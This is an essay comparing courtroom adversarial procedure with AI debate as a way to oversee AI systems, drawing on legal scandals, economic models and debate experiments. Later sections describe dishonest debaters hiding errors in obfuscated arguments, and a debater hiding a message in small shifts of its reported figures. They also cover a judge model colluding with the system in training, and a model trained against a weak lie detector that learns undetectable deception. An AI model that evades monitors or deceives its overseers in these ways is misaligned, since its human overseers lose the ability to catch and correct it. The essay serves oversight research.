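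Participants chose the culprit 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. Overall, they were right about half the time, little better than guessing. Each story had the same speaking order in every version, so some of the difference may be because two of the four stories were harder.

Only 30 percent of participants could identify which side had used a trick. Of those, 48 percent had chosen that side, compared with 63 percent of the other participants. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing a trick may lead people to discount the argument. But participants answered this question after their verdict, and people may also find it easier to see tricks in an argument they have already rejected.

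People who explained their verdict with physical evidence, such as marks in a carpet, were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. The study did not test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence improves their accuracy. It also had no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show that debate is worse than consultancy, where the same tricks might work even better because no opponent can reply.

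### Facts outside the text

In most of these experiments, the deciding fact was either in a fixed text, such as what the captain did in the story, or something a capable judge could work out, such as whether the program handled zero. Debaters could misread, distort or omit parts of the record, but the record itself was sound. Many of the failures in courts, by contrast, began with false records, such as Dookhan's certificates and Horizon's accounts.

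The COVID-19 study came closest to this, but its false sources were web pages on a subject that scientists had already studied, and the opposing debater had accurate sources. None of these experiments gave the judge a record that might be forged, or left the only evidence against a false record with the debater who relied on it. We therefore can't estimate from these results how often a debate judge would be right about bag seven. The 84 percent from the story experiment would be a poor guess, because those judges always had genuine quotations to rely on.

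Adding more AI systems does not supply missing evidence if they all work from the same record. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel of three copies of one model, which played a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and decided by discussion and majority vote whether a given text supported a claim. Compared with a single smaller model, the panel was reliably more accurate on two sets of claims and reliably less accurate on one, with no clear difference on the other three. Its second round of discussion mostly repeated the first. Ji points out that such a panel may notice a detail that one reader overlooked, but it cannot add a missing source. The panel also took the supplied text as given, so it did not have to judge whether the text was true.

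Some knowledge is also hard to quote. The New York debaters could settle a question with a few short passages, but a firearms examiner's opinion may rest on thousands of earlier comparisons that the examiner can't put into words. Michael and colleagues warn that AI systems may have similar knowledge, learned from very many examples, and that debate may not bring it out. They also suggest that debaters on unsettled scientific questions might one day propose experiments for the judge to carry out. For bag seven, a debater could propose reweighing any powder that is left.

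## Why adversarial testing exposed some errors and missed others

In economists' analyses, whether a contest between interested parties brings out the truth depends heavily on who has the facts. This helps explain why opponents could expose the weakness of the Bendectin claims but not the faults in Horizon.

### What silence tells a sceptical listener

The federal appeals judge Easterbrook explained in *Adversary Inferences* (1996) that a car salesman can mislead a naive customer without lying. If the salesman says a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon and doesn't mention the bumpers, the customer imagines it gets 40 and assumes the bumpers are strong. A sceptical customer reasons that the salesman would have said 36 if the car got 36, and would have mentioned the bumpers if they were any good.

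Suppose cars get 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40 miles to the gallon, with equal numbers of each, and every seller has a certificate proving the figure. If buyers assumed that any car whose certificate wasn't shown was average, at 30, the sellers of 35s and 40s would show theirs. The remaining cars average 25, so the sellers of 30s now gain by showing theirs too. That lowers the average to 22.5, so the sellers of 25s do the same. Only the sellers of 20s still show nothing, so buyers can infer that their cars get 20.

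Milgrom and Roberts (1985) applied this reasoning to courts and regulators in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They found that a decision maker who is sceptical, well informed and aware of what each party wants may not need competing parties. A less sophisticated decision maker can still reach the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose five documents bear on whether a driver was careless, two helping the claimant and three helping the driver. Each side produces the documents that help it, so even a juror who believes whatever she reads sees all five.

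Courts probably need the opposing party because people are not naturally sceptical enough when someone withholds information. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), people judged those who withheld information too favourably, so withholding it was often advantageous. Participants slowly corrected this mistake when the researchers told them after each round what the other person had withheld. Jurors usually hear one case and never find out what a party kept from them.

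For the contest to work on an unsophisticated juror, four things have to be true:

- **The parties' interests are opposed.** Gentzkow and Kamenica put this precisely: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.
- **Both sides have access to the facts.** If the driver's three documents are in the claimant's filing cabinet, he can't produce them and may not know they exist.
- **The parties can prove what they say.** A driver who remembers braking in time but has no witness or recording can only assert it.
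- **Nobody can forge evidence.** Otherwise the claimant can write a sixth document.

A juror's scepticism does not fully make up for missing access to information. She can hold silence against a party only if she knows the party has something to disclose. Easterbrook thought courts fall well short of what sceptical reasoning requires. Prosecutions for perjury are rare, neither lawyer knows everything the other side knows, and the law forbids some sound inferences. American prosecutors, for example, may not ask jurors to infer guilt from a defendant's refusal to testify. Easterbrook also doubted that adding a second lawyer was a good substitute for a judge who understands the subject.

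Adversarial testing does better in some economic models. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes one by Froeb and Kobayashi in which gathering evidence is like paying to toss a weighted coin. Heads help the plaintiff, tails help the defendant, and each side reports only the tosses that help it. The jury is biased and naively treats what it hears as a fair sample, but it still reaches the right answer, because useful evidence costs less for the side the facts favour, so that side presents more of it. But when Farmer and Pecorino changed how the jury's bias worked, they found that the contest could make the bias worse.

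### The cases against the four conditions

| Case | Condition that failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bendectin | None | Both sides could read the published studies |
| Breast implants | None | Both sides could read the research and question the court's experts |
| FBI hair comparison | Access to the facts | Nobody knew how many people's hair would match |
| Firearm comparison | Access to the facts | For decades, nobody had properly measured how often examiners were wrong |
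| Massachusetts drug laboratories | No forgery | A chemist invented results and tampered with samples |
| Post Office Horizon | Access to the facts | The Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs |
| AI output under proposed Rule 707 | Access to the facts, in some cases | The opponent may be unable to test the system |

The two disputes that met all four conditions were also civil cases against companies that could afford good lawyers and experts, so money may explain part of the difference. Even in those two cases, the science was not easy for judges to assess.

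The parties had opposed interests in every case, but opposed interests help little when a defendant pleads guilty and nobody contests the evidence. Before 2012, a defendant offered a lighter sentence for pleading guilty in a Massachusetts drug case had no particular reason to suspect the drug lab's certificate.

Defendants can also lack evidence either because the other side has not disclosed it or because it does not exist, and the two problems need different remedies. Disclosure would have helped Seema Misra, because the error logs existed. But disclosure could not have shown Santae Tribble's jury how rare a hair match was, because no one had done the research.

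### Experiments on who finds the facts

Defenders of the adversarial system often say that partisan lawyers investigate more thoroughly than neutral ones. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* by having 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a criminal case. A man named Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down, and the issue was self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter, and each fact cost more than the last. Half the students represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if their side won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student found were favourable.

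The partisans did not generally search harder. They bought more facts than the neutral students only when three-quarters of what they found went against them, averaging 26 compared with about 20. The judge also received no more facts in total from two partisans than from two neutral lawyers.

Partisan lawyers changed the balance of the facts presented. When the facts the lawyers found were split 25–75, two neutral lawyers passed on roughly the same split, while two partisans presented about 36–64. This shift protects the unlucky side if the first facts to turn up were unrepresentative, but makes a weak case look better than it is if they were representative. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, an even split became 60–40 in favour of the partisan's client.

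The students worked in separate cubicles, sometimes with no real opponent, and the researchers paired their choices afterwards. Every student could also buy facts at the same prices. Misra was the kind of underdog who should search hardest, but she could not have obtained Horizon's error logs however hard she tried.

An experiment by Block and colleagues (2000) compared inquisitorial and adversarial procedures in a dispute where one party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose because of a hidden fact. The referee who decided the case also controlled the investigation in the inquisitorial version, while in the adversarial version the parties controlled it and the referee stayed passive until the decision. When only Mr. Wrong knew the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent had a clue to the fact, the adversarial procedure did better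 on both measures, presumably because the opponent then knew what to ask about.

Misra's trial resembled the version without a clue. The undisclosed note about a bug at other branches might have given her lawyers one.

Block and Parker (2004) used some of the same data to study cases where the decisive fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees were still more accurate, while adversarial ones more often divided the stake equally. This contradicts Shin's prediction, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Shin's reason is that the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on whichever party is more likely to have the evidence. The referees may not have used the burden of proof as well as the model assumes. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production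 in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' better information against an investigator's neutrality and found that neither system is always better.

### Two experts who know the answer

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment that comes closer to AI debate. People had 60 seconds to answer each of several two-choice math problems. They earned 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. Before each problem, two participants acting as experts saw the correct answer, and each recommended one of the choices. One expert earned money when the people answering were right, and the other when they were wrong. Everyone knew this, but the people answering didn't know which expert was which.

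The participants did better than people who worked alone, even though in theory they should have ignored both experts, since nothing distinguished an honest recommendation from a lie. The improvement came from problems on which both experts told the truth, because participants tended to believe them when they agreed.

That result is encouraging for courts, but it may not apply to trained AI systems. The expert who was paid for wrong answers lost money by telling the truth, and a system trained to win would learn to stop telling the truth. Google DeepMind's critic similarly gradually stopped confirming correct solutions.

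Boudreau and McCubbins also tried adding fines for lying and a chance that the experimenter would replace a false recommendation with the right answer. Both often made the experts more truthful and the answers more accurate. Even a $1 fine could work as well as a larger one when the expert stood to gain $5.50. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons for their answers. They always ended up disagreeing, but their reasons still helped the participants choose. The participants could use their own knowledge to check a reason about a mathematics problem, whereas a jury could not have checked a reason for believing a drug certificate this way.

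### Criticisms of adversarial litigation

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, attacked the "fight" theory of justice in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He compared lawyers' tactics to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He objected that lawyers coached their own witnesses, confused honest ones, and held evidence back so the other side had no time to answer it. Disclosure rules have since made surprise evidence less common, especially in civil cases.

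Frank also worried that a party who could not pay for an investigation might lose for that reason alone. Keith Findley, a law professor who co-founded the Wisconsin Innocence Project, has made a similar argument about criminal trials, where the state has police and laboratories and most defendants have nothing comparable. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) found that an adversarial system can deliver a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But in that system each person's wealth limits much of the spending on investigation, so an inquisitorial system may still be better overall.

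Partisanship can distort testimony even when nobody means to lie. In two experiments, people watched a film of a fight, talked to a lawyer and testified a week later. Those whose lawyer represented one side tended to shift their accounts in that side's favour. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, suggest that lawyers also become biased, partly without noticing, as they build the evidence into a coherent story that fits their assigned role.

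Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, argued in 1975 that the adversarial system ranks truth too low among its aims. He wanted to require lawyers to reveal important facts even when these hurt their clients. He later wrote that a skilful cross-examiner can make a truthful witness look like a liar.

Fluet and Lanzi (2026) modelled this danger in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*. In their model, a party can hide evidence but not forge it, and the opponent's questions sometimes expose concealment and sometimes discredit an honest witness. Cross-examination makes decisions worse if the witness's own lawyer cannot respond. It shifts some errors from one side to the other, and both sides investigate less because evidence is less likely to win the case. Letting the witness's lawyer ask further questions reduces the errors, but the parties may still investigate less than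 they would without cross-examination.

A second round of questions can also restore jurors' trust in testimony they should reject. Prosecutors in the hair cases used it to persuade jurors to discount a correct concession that the hair might be someone else's. In the model, the help it gives honest witnesses outweighs this harm. Whether it does in real trials depends on how well each side's lawyers understand the evidence.

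The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known defence of the adversarial system. He argued that someone who investigates alone has to form an early theory of the case to guide the search, and then gives too little attention to whatever doesn't fit. Two opposing advocates, he thought, keep both theories under consideration until the judge has heard the evidence. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested part of this in 1972 by giving people a bias before they heard a case. The bias affected their verdicts less when two opposing people presented the facts than when one person presented them all. But the single presenter was not investigating anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether lone investigators stop looking too soon.

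The Massachusetts scandal fits Fuller's argument better. Annie Dookhan's supervisors attributed the warning signs to haste or a computer glitch, and no one with a reason to disagree saw the same evidence. Findley has written about a similar "tunnel vision" among police and prosecutors. Their investigations are largely one-sided even in an adversarial system, because a defence lawyer usually arrives after the police have settled on a suspect.

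### When the honest debater cannot find the error

AI debate can go wrong even when both systems have all the facts. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob wins because he can say which half of the range Alice miscounted. But if he knows only that her total is wrong, he can't direct the judge to the mistake.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that debates between people can produce what it called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for these, though they had already found remedies for several simpler tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose the more convenient meaning. In their remedy for AI systems, the opponent can question a copy of that debater saved earlier in the debate, which does not know what has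 been said since.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes, illustrates the problem. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors and proves it with a test that doesn't reveal what they are. The dishonest debater denies this, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and no factor above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater then makes the same complaint about the test, saying that its proof must contain a mistake that he cannot locate.

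Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find, while a mistake in a short proof should be easy to find. But they thought they could build arguments without this weakness for every physics question they had been studying. A debater picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if his answer is wrong. He argues for it as though he were sure, then adds another. After enough of these, he has either defended a true answer or supported a false answer with several false claims, and he need not know which claims are false.

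Suppose a dishonest debater's argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and the honest debater may have reached the answer by a shortcut the judge would not understand. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it probably contains a mistake.

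The 2018 theory avoided this by assuming the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In complexity theory, this shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class where a judge can quickly check a single written proof using random numbers.

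### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim instead of having to point out the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

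This removes the dishonest debater's advantage. If the prover can't locate the false step either, it can't consistently find estimates that are wrong in its favour. The estimator needs roughly as much computing power as the prover, rather than enough to solve an intractable problem.

The protocol works only if the honest side has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. An argument that needs 1,000 independent steps to hold is certain if every step is certain. If each step is 99.9 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A judge can't tell 99.9 percent from 100 percent, so the honest side may lose with such an argument even if it is right. Several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion would be more stable. It is still uncertain how many important questions have stable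 arguments.

### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A debater can also win honestly while pursuing another aim. Easterbrook pointed out that jurors know roughly what each party wants from a trial but not its full agenda, which may include interests in other cases. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) formalizes the corresponding problem in AI debate mathematically. An AI system might correctly argue that a drug works, while choosing and ordering true findings so that the judge also comes to trust the drug's maker.

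The model uses an earlier debate protocol in which one system reports a probability for each step of a long computation. A second system can stop the debate and dispute a figure, and the judge checks only that step. The judge estimates the right figure from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors, and the first system can shift its figures slightly without losing. These shifts can carry information about something the judge never asked about. In the model, doubling the number of rounds can roughly double the amount of information carried, and doubling the size of the shifts roughly quadruples it, until the whole message has been sent.

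Holland and colleagues propose that the second system also look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This limits the strategy they studied, but it gives the judge more work and does not rule out other hidden messages. They show that the protocol allows such messages, but not that any existing AI system sends them.

When the systems dispute a step in this protocol, the judge consults an "oracle", which could be human judgement, search results or a sensor reading. The proof that debate works takes the oracle as given. If the question is what bag seven weighed and the oracle is a worksheet with a false figure, both systems can follow the rules and the judge will still get the weight wrong.

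## Which courtroom devices would carry over to judging AI systems

The idea of borrowing from evidence law for AI debate dates from at least 2020, when the blog post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* pointed out that courts have long experience with high-stakes arguments before human judges. Many rules of evidence exist because certain arguments mislead people. For example, one American rule bars lawyers from using a person's character to show that the person acted in keeping with it. The post suggested training AI debaters to avoid such arguments, or having a mediator remove them before the debate judge sees them.

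One reader doubted that the rules had evolved towards truth, arguing that they might serve other purposes of the legal system and that the people who changed them could have been wrong about what misleads a jury. The post's author replied that truth is the rules' stated aim and that most exclusions make sense as corrections for jurors' mistakes. He conceded exceptions, such as the privilege that keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer secret. The reader's doubt seems justified, since courts went on admitting hair comparisons for decades largely because earlier courts had. AI developers can test a rule, though, by running the same debates with and without it and counting the correct verdicts.

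*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, includes legal institutions among possible blueprints for AI. Its main examples are the law on employees and other agents, trustees' duty of loyalty, and shareholders' rights, rather than trials. It also warns that most laws assume human abilities and limits. A courtroom device may therefore fail in AI debate if it relies on something AI systems lack, or work better if they are free of a human limit that held it back.

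### Screening arguments

A court's screening of evidence works only if the jury never hears what is excluded. Software can guarantee this by deleting a passage before the debate judge reads it. Such screening would be useful because the rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues tested moved people's verdicts towards whichever side used them. The debates in that study already followed a rule familiar to trial lawyers, which barred debaters from introducing new evidence in their rebuttals so that nobody could save a fact until the opponent had no chance to answer.

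Some rules are easy to automate, such as a word limit or a ban on text made to look like the judge's own comments. Others need judgment, such as Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. If an AI model does this weighing, the debaters can learn to exploit that model too.

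Even a simple rule can exclude good evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure called a Tribunal on 300 claims. Two AI advocates propose quotations that support or refute a claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An AI auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing the advocate's account of what it shows. Fixed rules turn the auditor's findings into a verdict or an abstention.

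One claim was that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10, 10.9 and 8.2 percent, and three AI judges working alone correctly called the claim false. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In the version the researchers describe in detail, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the comparison because the claim didn't specify a period.

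Rules that screen arguments by their form should carry over well, but rules that screen by substance need testing first to find out which arguments mislead judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting debaters block types of claim that people are likely to misjudge systematically. Removing an argument seems safer than training debaters not to make it, because training might only teach them to disguise it.

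### Authenticated sources and signed records

Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, as it did in the New York story experiment, but a genuine quotation may have nothing to do with the claim. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues had the Tribunal judge the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, but gave it only passages written for other claims. One passage identified the source of an unrelated statement as a prank website called React 365. Both advocates quoted this as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the Tribunal ruled the claim false.

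For a fact such as the weight of bag seven, authentication has to start before anyone writes the document. A laboratory scale could use a secret key to attach a digital signature to each reading, and send a copy to someone outside the laboratory. The signature would let anyone, including a debate judge who knows no chemistry, confirm that the reading came from that scale and that nobody has changed it since.

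Signed readings from measuring equipment carry over well, and disputes about the physical world need them more than any other courtroom device. But the debaters can't provide them, because someone has to install the equipment before the dispute begins. A signed reading from a scale also would not show whose powder was weighed.

### Cross-examination and disclosure

Cross-examination depends on a witness who knows something and a lawyer who knows what to ask. AI systems have some advantages here. If the same model argues both sides, neither side is better at questioning. The opponent can also repeat a question any number of times.

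Barnes and Christiano proposed questioning a saved copy of a debater, which is a good way to catch a debater that changes the meaning of a word. Suppose one system argues that the 19 bags weigh over 14 grams, using weights that include the plastic, and elsewhere defends the scale's accuracy using weights that exclude it. A judge who sees only the last claim in one line of argument would miss the switch. Buhl and colleagues warn that the prover-estimator protocol has this weakness because it lacks cross-examination, and they hope later protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

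Cross-examination carries over, and it should test consistency better in AI debate than it does in court. But it can't reveal what neither debater knows. The chemist who weighed bag seven is not in the debate, and questioning a model about her worksheet is like questioning a colleague who has only read her file.

Disclosure is easier to arrange between AI systems than between litigants. The Post Office had a duty to hand over Horizon's error logs and did not, whereas whoever sets up an AI debate can give both systems the same files. *Debating Truth* (2025) describes a claim-checking system in which both debaters got the same files. This would not have been possible if a third party had held the files, as Fujitsu held the error logs.

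A debater may also have learned things in training that appear in no file, and it can choose which of them to mention, much like the honest but selective debater that Holland and colleagues describe. Giving the opponent an automatic record of every search and calculation the debater runs would partly remedy this. If the debater looked up ten studies and cited the only favourable one, the opponent could point that out.

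Equal access to evidence also affects how a judge should treat silence. The judging instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tell the judge to treat any unanswered argument as conceded. That is reasonable when both sides have the same evidence, but if only one system can see the worksheet, the other's silence may just mean that it couldn't check the claim.

### Testing on known answers

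Black-box studies of firearms examiners came late and required hundreds of volunteers, but researchers can test a debate system on thousands of questions with known answers, using the same model every time. About 3,000 debates without a wrong verdict would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1 percent, by the method PCAST used for firearms examiners, and no forensic examiner could take a test that long.

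The tests should cover a critic's reasons as well as its verdicts. A critic may correctly reject a solution because of a mistake that isn't there, and so be right only by luck. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions with the errors already marked, so researchers can check whether a critic found the real one. It argues that without this check, we can be less confident that a method will work on new problems.

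The results of debate also depend on who judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges correct themselves but gave weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings. A developer who runs 3,000 debates with an AI judge has therefore not measured how well human judges would do.

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which Kolt and colleagues list among the known problems with current AI systems. Firearms examiners knew they were in a study too, so Houston's laboratory disguised test bullets as casework. AI developers can mix test questions into ordinary work, but a capable model may spot an artificial question more easily than an examiner spots a planted bullet. Questions with known answers may also be easier than the ones people need debate for.

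Even so, known-answer testing probably gains the most from the move to AI. Testers can also plant false documents, for example by altering one laboratory worksheet in twenty, and count how often the debate exposes them. This would measure the failure that the story experiments left out.

### A neutral AI expert

The court-appointed expert would be hard to carry over to AI debate. Its counterpart would be a third AI system that advises the judge, but debate exists because people don't know whether they can trust what a capable AI system tells them. If developers had a system they knew to be honest and well informed, they could ask it the original question and skip the debate.

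An audience member made a similar point after *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, when he suggested copying scientific peer review, in which authors argue for what they believe. The speaker answered that peer review works because we are fairly sure people believe the claims they choose to defend, but that we shouldn't assume the same of a language model. He compared judging a model to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

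A dishonest adviser might also cooperate with a debater. Buhl and colleagues consider this risk for an AI model that stands in for human judges. The model might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They suggest testing whether the model is capable of such a scheme, but doubt that an argument based on inability would hold for sufficiently capable models.

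An honest adviser may still share the debaters' blind spots. Copies of the same model would share the most, but a model from another company may not be much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors overlap, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the overlap extends to a different kind of AI judge.

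Pavlíček and colleagues expected an auditor from another company to make the Tribunal more independent, but it did not. When Alibaba's larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma each judged alone, both were wrong on the same 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The larger and smaller Qwen models' errors were less similar to each other, so whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how independent they are.

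A general-purpose AI expert is therefore a poor substitute for a court-appointed expert. A narrow tool with a measured error rate, such as a program that checks arithmetic, is better because nobody has to trust its motives. For bag seven, the most useful neutral adviser would be a person who could reweigh the bag on another scale.

### Repeated debates as a form of appeal

An appeals court mostly reviews whether the trial followed the rules, and usually defers to the trial court on the facts. An AI debate can instead easily be rerun from the start. Buhl and colleagues propose repeating debates to check research papers written by an AI system. A separately trained version of the system would debate each paper several times, and people would use the paper only if it passed every debate.

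If a false paper passes one debate 10 percent of the time and the debates are independent, it passes all five only once in 100,000 attempts. But five debates between copies of the same model are not independent. If the paper has a flaw that the model can't detect, it may pass all five as easily as one. Repetition also rejects more good papers, since one that passes each debate 95 percent of the time passes five independent debates only 77 percent of the time.

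Reruns can still show how much a verdict depends on chance. Pavlíček and colleagues asked one model to judge each claim five times with the evidence in a different order. Taking the majority verdict raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 196 out of 300.

Review by a different procedure helped about as much. The total was 195 when a Tribunal verdict replaced the same model's own. Across all six versions of the Tribunal, such replacements improved accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points but overturned four or five of every 100 correct verdicts. A panel's verdicts can also be hard to interpret. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of its decisions, and the researchers could not tell how accurate it was without human experts.

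Appeal carries over as a cheap way to find unstable verdicts. Correcting a stable mistake takes new evidence or a judge with different weaknesses.

### Penalties for lying

A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the threat works only if the witness fears it. Training can change an AI system's behaviour directly, so developers don't need it to fear punishment. But they have to catch a lie before they can train against it, and training rewards any lie they miss.

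*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured the effects of imperfect lie detection. The detector checked a small language model's internal activity for signs of deception. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught lost 1, and a lie that it missed earned 2.

If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, which is less than the 1 point for honesty when d is above one third. So a witness who can't tell which lies would succeed should tell the truth, even if the detector catches only half of all lies.

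When trained with a method that let it learn from its own attempts, the model, unlike that witness, gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75 percent of lies. It had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed over thousands of training attempts, far more practice than a perjurer gets. When trained only on a fixed set of example answers, it gave deceptive answers less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates.

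Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. They used small models, so it is unclear whether the same thresholds hold for larger ones. Penalties for lying can carry over to AI debate, but a weak detector may be worse than none, because training against it can teach a model to lie undetectably. Such penalties also don't prevent a debater from quoting a forged worksheet in good faith.

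### The burden of proof and bag seven

When the evidence is unclear, a court rules against the party that bears the burden of proof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that an AI system could do the same only if it recognised when the evidence was too weak.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds a burden of proof into a procedure for questioning one AI system. A person sets an acceptance threshold in advance and checks the system's claim one detail at a time. The claim fails if it fails any check or has not reached the threshold when the rounds run out.

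Adding checks stops more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a claim must pass every check, and each check independently passes half of false claims and 95 percent of true ones. Five checks would let through 3 percent of false claims and 77 percent of true ones. Ten would let through 0.1 percent and 60 percent.

The burden of proof should carry over well, because it needs only a rule set before the debate. The people who will use the answer have to choose the threshold of proof, since they, not the debaters, suffer the consequences of a mistake.

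Suppose two AI systems debate whether bag seven contains cocaine, and the first cites a laboratory record of a positive test. Before seeing the record, the judge thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The test comes back positive 90 percent of the time when cocaine is present and 2 percent of the time when it is absent. Whatever is in the bag, there is also a 5 percent chance that someone forged the record to show a positive result.

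If the bag contains cocaine, the probability of a positive record is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.905. If it does not, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.069. With even odds at the start, the probability of cocaine after seeing the record is

0.905 / (0.905 + 0.069) ≈ 93 percent

If accepting a false claim is 20 times as bad as rejecting a true one, the judge needs to be more than 20/21, or about 95 percent, sure to accept a claim. The judge is not that sure of this one. If better custody cuts the chance of forgery to 1 percent, the two probabilities become 0.901 and 0.0298, and the judge's belief rises to about 97 percent. That is enough to accept the claim, even though the chemistry is the same.

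With a 5 percent chance of forgery, even a perfect chemical test would raise the judge's confidence only to 1/1.05, or exactly 20/21, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. With the original test, the chance of forgery has to be below about 2.6 percent for the judge to exceed the threshold.

A second positive test helps only if the forger could not have faked it too. If the same person could have forged both records, two positive results leave the judge about 94 percent confident. If a separate laboratory tests its own sample and keeps its own records, with the same error rates and an independent 5 percent chance of forgery, her confidence rises above 99 percent.

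An opponent can also make up for weak custody, but only with access to the right records. Suppose the second system can read the instrument's log and would expose a forgery 80 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the judge's belief rises from 93 percent to about 97 percent, much as it would with better custody. If it can't see the log, her belief should not change when it raises no objection.

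The 5 percent is the hardest of these numbers to obtain because forgers don't report their forgeries, whereas laboratories can measure a test's error rates on known samples. A judge who doesn't know whether the figure is 1 percent or 5 percent can't say whether the claim meets the burden of proof.

### When the burden is not met

When a claim is 93 percent likely to be true, the debate judge could reject it, abstain or report her uncertainty. A court would reject it, and here that does less harm on average than accepting it. Of 100 such claims, about 93 are true. Rejecting them all does 93 units of harm, one for each true claim, while accepting them all does 140, 20 for each of the seven false claims.

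The same rule would do harm in training. If the second system wins whenever the claim is rejected, training would reward it 93 times out of 100 for denying something true. It would soon learn to win without evidence, by raising a little doubt about any record. A criminal defence lawyer may properly do this because the law deliberately favours the accused, but developers who want honest debaters have no reason to favour the system that denies the claim.

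If the judge abstains and neither system gets a reward, training doesn't encourage the wrong answer on that claim, but the systems also learn nothing from the debate. This can waste a lot of debates, as the Tribunal abstained on almost half of its claims. Abstention also gives a losing system a reason to confuse the judge. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and an abstention 0, a system with no good argument gains a point by getting the judge to abstain. Penalising both systems for an abstention would punish the honest one for the other's tactics.

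Abstention makes more sense when people use a trained system. Buhl and colleagues note that the prover-estimator protocol gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities would alter the result. They say this is safe, but not very useful if it happens for a large share of the questions people care about.

The third option is to report 93 percent and base the reward on that figure. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes such a scheme. A judge who is 75 percent confident gives one debater a small reward and the other a small penalty. She can stay at 50 percent if one side argued better but hasn't fully made its case. For bag seven, most of the reward would go to the system that is probably right.

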